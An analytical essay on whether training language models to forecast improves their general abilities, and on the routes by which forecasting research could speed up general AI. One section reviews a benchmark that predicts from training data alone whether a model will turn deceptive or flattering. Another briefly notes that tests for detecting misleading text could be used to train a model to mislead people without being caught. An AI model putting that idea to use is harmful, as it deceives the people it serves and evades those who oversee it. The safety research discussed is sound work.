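Training improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' model on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. The starting score was hardly better than answering 50% to every question. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the score only to 0.239, and an untrained model seven times larger scored 0.211.

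The average gap between the model's probabilities and how often events happened also fell, from 0.218 to 0.104. If the gap was the same size at every probability, the reliability term would be the gap squared and would have fallen from 0.047 to 0.011, accounting for 0.036 of the total improvement of 0.068. The same calculation on Turtel and colleagues' own 500 test questions gives 0.026 out of 0.045. Better calibration therefore probably accounts for about half the gain, though an uneven gap would change the estimate.

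Leakage may also have affected these results. Turtel and colleagues tested the model on forecasts from February 2025 onward, and say that all the training events happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues point out that nobody has published a knowledge cutoff for Qwen3 models, which came out in April 2025. The untrained model's poor score suggests that it didn't remember many of the outcomes.

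Ye and colleagues measured more directly what their model had learned. On questions from March to May 2026, training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. (These questions often have several possible answers, and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so it can reach 2.) They then gave four models the articles that their model had found before and after training, and had them forecast from those articles alone.

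All four forecast better with the articles the trained model had found, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by 0.058 to 0.060. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and about a fifth from finding better evidence. Of these two skills, finding evidence would more obviously help with other research tasks.

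AlphaBet also beat the untrained model by 0.035 when neither had any articles, so part of what it learned was how to set probabilities better regardless of the evidence. But the answer it rated most likely was also right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Simply making forecasts bolder or more cautious can't change which answer ranks first, so AlphaBet must have learned something besides calibration. That could be better reasoning, or rules of thumb that work mainly for forecasting, such as expecting official announcements to come late.

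Training a model to forecast can even make it use its tools less. Ye and colleagues trained another copy of the same model with OpenForecaster's method, which provides the articles instead of making the model search for them. When they let this copy search, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was slightly worse than the untrained model's on one test and slightly better on another, and both differences could be due to chance.

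Han and colleagues make the strongest claim about general ability, concluding that training their three models to forecast made them better at gathering information and reasoning in general. Every evening for eight days, the models searched the web and forecast events due the next day. A day later, the software looked up the outcomes and updated the models, discarding the questions it couldn't resolve (about 36% over five days of observation). The models' forecasts improved in most subjects. The models also did better on multiple-choice and numeric questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones.

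The improvement on new formats is encouraging, especially since OpenForecaster had trouble switching between formats. But every question still asked for a forecast, usually for the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85 degrees. The models could also visit prediction markets. A model that learned to look up the odds on Polymarket would forecast better in every format without reasoning any better. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these sites can give a model a substantial advantage, and leave their effect for later research.

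### Lessons from training on other tasks

Researchers who train models on other subjects often do test what else changes. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The models also got better at following instructions and at answering questions on general knowledge and science (GPQA-Diamond), so training on one narrow subject can improve apparently unrelated abilities.

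Training a model on one task doesn't always improve its other abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models saved partway through their initial training, and their scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, lowered those scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Halawi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for their 2024 forecaster, so their method may have been more likely to damage other abilities than today's methods are.

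The training tasks in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) are closer to forecasting, because they were mostly writing, following instructions and making decisions in described situations. None were chosen to teach mathematics or science. The table shows accuracy after training and the change in percentage points.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
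|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96.6 (+0.2) | 62.1 (−0.7) | 81.3 (+0.6) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 96.1 (+0.6) | 58.7 (+7.1) | 92.7 (+2.6) |

The same training barely improved one model's other abilities but may have improved the second model's quite a lot. A developer could make a similar table for a forecasting model in a few hours.

These differences may arise because training on almost any subject teaches a model to use abilities it already has, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. A model that has already learned to do this has less to gain. Chandak and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Training on their questions raised the forecasting accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning, by 25 percentage points, and it overtook much larger models. Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, improved less. If this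 explanation is right, the most advanced general models would gain little outside forecasting from the same training, because their developers have already given them a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Chandak and colleagues are more hopeful that training a model to forecast will improve its other abilities, an effect that people who want AI forecasters developed before general AI would rather avoid. They argue that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for information efficiently and update its beliefs correctly, all of which are old problems in the search for general intelligence. They think training forecasters on a larger scale "may lead to emergent improvements" in these abilities, but their experiments are too small to test this.

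### How to find out

The easiest test is to compare OpenForecaster and Turtel and colleagues' model with the Qwen3 models they came from, giving each pair the same coding, mathematics and agent tasks and the same limit on how long they can reason. Anyone could do this without new training, because all of these models are public.

This would show whether other abilities had changed, but not why. To find out why, researchers could prepare five copies of one model and test them all on the same tasks.

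| Copy | What the researchers do to it |
|---|---|
| Untouched | Nothing |
| Corrected | Adjust its stated probabilities with a formula |
| Forecasting | Train it on yes-or-no questions about events it doesn't know |
| Shuffled | Train it on the same questions, with the outcomes randomly swapped among them |
| Reading | Train it on the same number of questions whose answers are in the articles it receives |

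The shuffled copy could learn how often the answer is Yes, and it would become more cautious and get used to the format, but it couldn't learn to predict individual answers. The reading copy would get the general benefits of reinforcement learning on news, without practice in judging uncertain events.

If the forecasting copy became better calibrated on science questions but the corrected copy did equally well, a formula could have produced the same improvement as the training. A more demanding test is to measure how often the model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Making every probability more or less extreme can't change this rate. If the rate improved, the model would have become better at recognizing its own mistakes, which is useful even if it makes just as many.

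To show stronger reasoning, the forecasting copy would have to solve more programming and mathematics problems than all the other copies, including the reading copy. Researchers should also let each copy try every problem many times. If the forecasting copy solved on its first try only problems that the untouched copy solved at least once in 64 tries, the training would have made existing ability more dependable without adding to it. That could still be valuable to an AI company.

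The tests would have to be large. If two copies can each solve about 60% of problems, their scores on a 200-problem test can easily differ by up to 10 percentage points by chance. With 2,000 problems, that falls to about 3 points. Giving every copy the same problems reduces it further.

This wouldn't cost much. OpenForecaster's final training run took about 1,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, three such runs would cost about $9,000, far less than a typical grant in Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times and include at least one large model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, since a small model might gain abilities that the most advanced models already have.

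## By what routes could forecasting work speed up general AI, and how much?

Forecasting work could speed up general AI even if training a model to forecast didn't improve its other abilities. AI companies could reuse the questions and methods, compete on the benchmarks, or sell to the same customers. They could also use forecasts to choose which AI experiments to run, and most of the direct evidence is about this last route.

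How much forecasting work brings general AI forward depends on how much it speeds up AI progress and how soon AI companies would have got the same benefit anyway. Suppose outsiders publish a method that makes progress 2% faster, and the companies would otherwise have found it six months later. General AI then arrives about 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 months sooner, or just under four days. If the method makes progress 20% faster and the companies would otherwise have found it two years later, general AI arrives almost five months sooner.

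### Training data and environments

Resolved questions, an archive of dated news and a scoring program together make a reinforcement learning environment, a task that a model can practice for automatic rewards. An AI company could add this environment to the mathematics and programming tasks it already uses to train general models. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* because they expect it to help general models reason about uncertain situations. They also want much larger training sets, and think developers could go from about 10,000 questions to more than 100,000 by combining prediction markets, public statistics and web pages.

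An AI company wouldn't save much by using someone else's finished set of questions, since OpenForecaster's set cost only about $3,000 to make. The questions also go out of date, because the next general model's training data will cover the events. A program that writes and checks new questions is more useful, since a company can rerun it for every model. FutureSearch's second grant paid for public research on such programs.

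Forecasting questions also give a noisier training signal than programming tasks, where a developer can run the model's program and find out at once whether it works. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will beat one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes around 340 unrelated questions like this to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

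A model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions by guessing, so Lee and colleagues suggest also rewarding it for consistent reasoning and for correct answers to related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the polls in October. This could produce better forecasters, but it would also make the data more useful for training general reasoning, which may increase spillover.

### Benchmarks as targets

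In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving listed "benchmark-climbing" among the risks but also hoped that public test results would start a "race to the top" among AI developers. In both cases, developers respond to a benchmark by trying to raise their scores, and whether that is good depends on how they do it.

A developer can raise a ForecastBench score with a formula that corrects hedging, which does nothing for general AI. Better web search or a more capable general model also raises the score, and either one helps with many other tasks. The score doesn't distinguish between these improvements.

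In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects good benchmarks to improve AI forecasting for a long time because people will keep working to beat them, so he groups measuring forecasting ability with advancing it. ForecastBench has attracted entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. But AI companies had strong reasons to improve search and reasoning before ForecastBench existed, so it has probably changed their priorities only a little.

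A benchmark would have more effect if it drew attention to a valuable skill that AI companies had neglected. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduced a test of how well models choose and interpret AI experiments. The paper suggests that AI companies may not yet be training models directly for this skill. If so, a well-known test could encourage them to start, even though the tasks are private.

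### Research agents

Forecasters need to find reliable information, so a forecasting company that became much better at this would also have a better research agent for other purposes. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to give a general agent forecasting ability. Developers could make forecasting part of the agent's training, or the agent could query a separate forecaster whenever it needs a probability. For example, an agent advising a company on a new technology could request the probability that competitors will adopt it. A separate forecaster is easier to restrict, because its owner can refuse certain questions or customers.

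So far, forecasting seems to have gained more from general research agents than it has contributed to them. Lee and colleagues recommend starting from products like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. In AlphaBet, only about a fifth of the gain from training came from finding better evidence. If forecasting developers ignored Finnveden's advice to leave general agents to industry and built better ones, AI companies would probably catch up within months, so the effect on general AI would be small.

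### Open models and methods

The released OpenForecaster model has 8 billion parameters, too small to be of much use to a leading AI company. Such a company could also repeat the final training run for about $3,000 in computing. It would gain more from knowing which methods failed, because it could avoid trying them.

For example, Ye and colleagues found that a standard step in reinforcement learning makes AI forecasters overconfident. The same problem could arise when training a model to estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or that an experiment will work. But OpenForecaster's developers had already dropped the step, which suggests that AI companies would soon have found the problem.

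Open releases also let outsiders test whether training a model to forecast improved its other abilities. If developers release nothing, only they can test this.

### Commercial demand

Most forecasting companies run their systems on general models, so part of what forecasting customers pay goes to AI companies. The amounts are small for the AI industry. Even ten million forecasts a year at $2 each would bring in only $20 million, and the forecasting companies would keep some of that.

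Customers may matter more because of the kind of AI they want. A trader makes money by forecasting better than other traders. Lee and colleagues note that trading is zero-sum, so a forecaster that everyone can use won't let more people make extra profits. Traders therefore have a reason to keep paying for better AI than their competitors have, which often means the newest general model.

This gives AI companies one more reason to improve their models, on top of demand from programmers, offices and other users. The two industries are already linked. Thinking Machines Lab invested in Mantic and published an account of how Mantic trained its forecaster. Private money would now support most of this demand even without charitable grants.

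### Predicting which AI experiments will work

AI systems can suggest experiments much faster than companies can run them. Training a large model is slow and expensive, so a researcher who could predict the result would save the computing power for experiments with less certain outcomes.

Until recently, general models were bad at predicting which AI research ideas would work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could pick which idea in each of 1,585 pairs had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could search for earlier papers. A model trained on about 7,000 older pairs got 77% right, according to Lee and colleagues. Much like a world-event forecaster, it was trained on past outcomes and tested on later ones. One proposed use was to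 reward other AI systems for suggesting better ideas.

Others have since collected much more data of this kind. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards.

By late 2026, the best general models could make useful predictions without this training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions. For one program, which identified authors by counting words, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions. This cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. The researchers ran the changes and asked five models to predict each new score from the old score, the idea and the code.

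Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of 269 cases, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the results (R² of 0.49). But it underestimated large effects, typically predicting an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual improvement was 2.

Forecasts that have a 0.7 correlation with true effects can save a researcher several experiments. Suppose a researcher has 16 ideas whose true effects follow a bell curve. On average, the best of the 16 will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the idea that the model ranks first will be 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations above it. Without forecasts, the researcher would have to test about six ideas chosen at random and keep the best to do as well.

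Real savings would probably be smaller. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would make the score worse, to get a wide range of results. A researcher's own list contains only ideas that seem promising, and these are harder to tell apart. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that forecasts can help people decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace them.

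*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) measures savings more directly. AI researchers often start a batch of training runs with different settings, called a sweep, and stop the ones that fall behind. GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run to continue after each sweep had used 20% of its budget. In sweeps for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, Sol's choices came close to the best final result. Following them took 33.5% and 42.6% less of the training budget than continuing the runs that were already ahead. But its forecasts did not help with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

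Suppose a company uses 10% of its computing power for sweeps and forecasts save 40% of that, freeing 4% of its total computing power for other uses. If its progress also speeds up by 4%, and outside forecasting work gives it the method three months early, general AI arrives 0.12 months sooner, or about four days. The 10%, the three months and the proportional speedup are assumptions. If AI systems come to do most of the research, choosing experiments well could affect much more than 10% of a company's computing power.

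### Where the research skill comes from

All these recent results come from general models. A forecasting charity or startup adds to the danger only if its work makes those models better at predicting experiments or leads AI companies to use the predictions sooner.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions of AI experiments' results depend heavily on records of earlier experiments. The researchers collected 2,653 records from nine kinds of AI research, covering experiments that had taken about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Across five of the nine, adding records from the same kind of research raised the average rank correlation between Claude Opus 5's predictions and the results from 0.51 to 0.77.

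They tested 13 models in one of the five. The weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest reasoning setting raised the correlation to 0.89.

Records from other research raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in five pretraining projects, even when the model had no earlier results from the project it was predicting. Wang and colleagues then simulated a research program limited to 24 experiments. Records from the same project improved the best result by 15.8%, and records from other projects by 11.6%.

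Forecasting companies lack the many records of AI experiments that large AI companies have. Training a forecaster on elections and wars is a poor substitute for training it on the results of earlier changes to a model's training data. Wang and colleagues warn that better predictions could speed up AI development or favor organizations with large archives of experiments. A donor who paid for a public archive of these experiments would help general AI much more directly than one who paid for better election forecasts.

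Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained on world events also gets better at predicting experiments. Bansal and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could give the same 269 ideas to Turtel and colleagues' forecaster and to the Qwen3-32B model it came from. If the forecaster did better, that would be direct evidence of spillover into AI research.

### Predicting misalignment

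Predicting the results of a training run can also make AI safer. Training a model on narrowly flawed data, such as bad financial advice, sometimes makes it behave badly in many other ways. Developers usually find this out by testing the model afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict such failures from the training data alone. Its September 2026 benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and flattery.

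Leading general models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't.

Chen and colleagues built a scaffold that scored 0.80. An AI agent reads samples of the data and writes a report. A model then rates how strongly the data encourages the failure and how broadly it encourages bad behavior. A statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model being trained already shows it. The scaffold's Brier score was 0.134. Failures appeared in about 22% of cases, so always predicting 22% would have scored about 0.172.

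The forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to use for choosing training data. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but they improved little in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use models.

The benchmarks are too different to compare scores, but general models seem to have become useful for predicting performance before predicting misalignment. If so, AI companies will get forecasts that speed up their research as general models improve, but someone will have to build safety forecasts deliberately. This is a good reason for charities to fund safety forecasts.

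Such work could still speed up AI. Someone could change the scaffold to predict which data will make a model better at programming. Chen and colleagues also hope the scaffold will catch problems when AI systems run training experiments without human supervision. If it does, a company might let AI do more of its research.

People also carry skills between these projects. Chen Yueh-Han helped write Halawi and colleagues' 2024 paper on forecasting world events and the first ForecastBench paper, then worked on both *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* and *Alignment Forecasting*. Someone who learns these skills under a grant for election forecasting can later use them in AI research, AI safety or both.

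### Coefficient Giving's reasons for expecting a benefit

Coefficient Giving expected its 2025 call to do more good than harm, partly because the funding was modest and went to downstream uses of models. It also thought that helping models express knowledge accurately would make them more transparent and truthful, and it tried to keep the call from encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

The call's funding was modest, with a planned budget of up to $10 million. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported the four companies' planned capital spending, which pays for things like data centers and chips. The grants would equal about 0.0014% of that $725 billion, or what the companies spend in about seven minutes. If a dollar of grants sped up AI only as much as a dollar of this spending, the grants would bring general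 AI forward by about seven minutes. To bring it forward by a month, they would have to be about 6,000 times as effective per dollar.

That seems unlikely for most forecasting projects, but the small share doesn't rule it out. Much of the $725 billion buys equipment that only one company can use, while any company can copy a published idea for free. If an idea made all this equipment 0.1% more productive, it would be worth $725 million a year, or more than 70 times the planned budget. Small grants can also influence what larger organizations do. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 toward ForecastBench, which two leading AI companies later entered.

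The grants might do much good despite the small budget, because far less money goes into forecasting than into general AI. A small grant can do the most good in the parts of forecasting that private investors neglect.

The argument about downstream tasks is convincing for tools that explain forecasts or break vague questions into precise ones. It is less convincing for automatic question writing, which the call also invited, because Coefficient Giving expected this work to improve the training of AI forecasters, and anyone training a general model could use the same questions.

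Accurate and calibrated models would probably be easier to supervise, as Coefficient Giving hoped. But an AI that does research also needs to know how uncertain its results are. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. Better calibration might correct this weakness and make AI research faster.

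Claude Opus 5.5 is already very good at choosing experiments despite such weaknesses. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, it needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each task to reach the same result, although the estimate is uncertain (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models have improved more slowly at predicting exact results. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed only about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the last score would repeat and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

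The restriction on agentic abilities is hard to apply to forecasting. The best AI forecasters decide what to search for, read the results and search again, so they are already agents. Coefficient Giving gave FutureSearch and the entries in Metaculus's tournaments as examples of work it had in mind. It could still refuse to fund systems that make trades or run experiments by themselves. Deceptive abilities are easier to avoid, though Coefficient Giving also asked for tests of whether models can detect misleading text, and someone could use such tests to train a model to mislead people without getting caught.

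Coefficient Giving's reasons are therefore strongest for tools that help people ask better questions and understand the answers, and weaker for training data and research agents, which AI companies can use directly.

### How the lead changes

If a project brings useful forecasting forward by a months and general AI forward by b months, the lead (the time between the two) grows by a − b months. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

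| | Useful forecasting arrives | General AI arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Project with a = 6, b = 0.5 | Month 18 | Month 35.5 | 17.5 months |
| Project with a = 6, b = 8 | Month 18 | Month 28 | 10 months |

In the second row, people have 5.5 more months to use good forecasts before general AI arrives. In the third row, they get the forecasts sooner but have two fewer months to use them.

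These figures overstate the value of a temporary gain. Suppose the project builds a specialized forecaster that is six months ahead of general models, about the smallest lead that current contests suggest, and general models catch up in month 24. A government negotiating an AI treaty in month 20 has better forecasts because of the project, but one negotiating in month 30 would have had equally good forecasts anyway. For the second government, *a* is zero, but general AI still arrives half a month sooner.

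Let p be the chance that an important decision falls in the six months when the project makes a difference. The average gain is then p × a − b. With a = 6, the project breaks even at a p of one twelfth, or about 8%, if b is 0.5, and at one third if b is 2.

Part of the benefit could last longer if officials use their extra six months of experience with forecasts, or if the company keeps its lead by adding its scaffold to each new general model.

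But if general AI arrives earlier, everyone preparing for it has less time, including engineers and lawmakers who never look at a forecast. If each month they lose matters five times as much as a month of forecasting lead, the project with b = 0.5 needs a 42% chance that the decision falls in its six months. A temporary advantage is therefore worth pursuing mainly when b is very small or an important decision is close.

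### Keeping the spillover small

Developers can keep b low by leaving the general model unchanged. They can correct its probabilities with a formula, or build tools that explain forecasts and turn policy problems into precise questions. But a formula can't give a model better judgment, and the next general model may be able to do what the tools do, so this approach also lowers a or makes it shorter-lived.

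They could also limit which questions a forecaster answers. A regulator may need to know whether AI will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack by next summer, so that people can prepare. A company building a model wants to know which of two datasets will make the model better at programming. A forecasting service could refuse questions whose answers would mainly help someone choose an experiment, with an exception for predictions of misalignment. The service would lose some business from AI companies, whose decisions Finnveden especially wants to improve, and some of them would reword their questions to get around the limit.

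Keeping questions, training methods and models private makes them harder for AI companies to reuse. Jaffe and Sherburn also withhold their tasks, but to stop models from learning the answers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results or building on the work. If developers also restrict who can get the forecasts, they may give a few rich customers an advantage.

Besides ranking complete systems, benchmark organizers could rank forecasting methods by how much each improves the same fixed model. A company couldn't rise in this second ranking just by entering a more capable model. The organizers would have to choose a new model from time to time and run every method on it. Buyers would learn less from the second ranking about which system is best, and developers would probably give it less attention.

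Funders can refuse projects whose main result would be a better way to train general models. For example, Finnveden wants models that know nothing about recent decades. These would probably have to learn largely from text written by other models, and he doesn't recommend working on how to train them that way, because he thinks it would be very useful for general AI. A funder who follows his advice has to wait for AI companies to solve the problem, and may go without one of the few quick tests of whether AI can forecast decades ahead.
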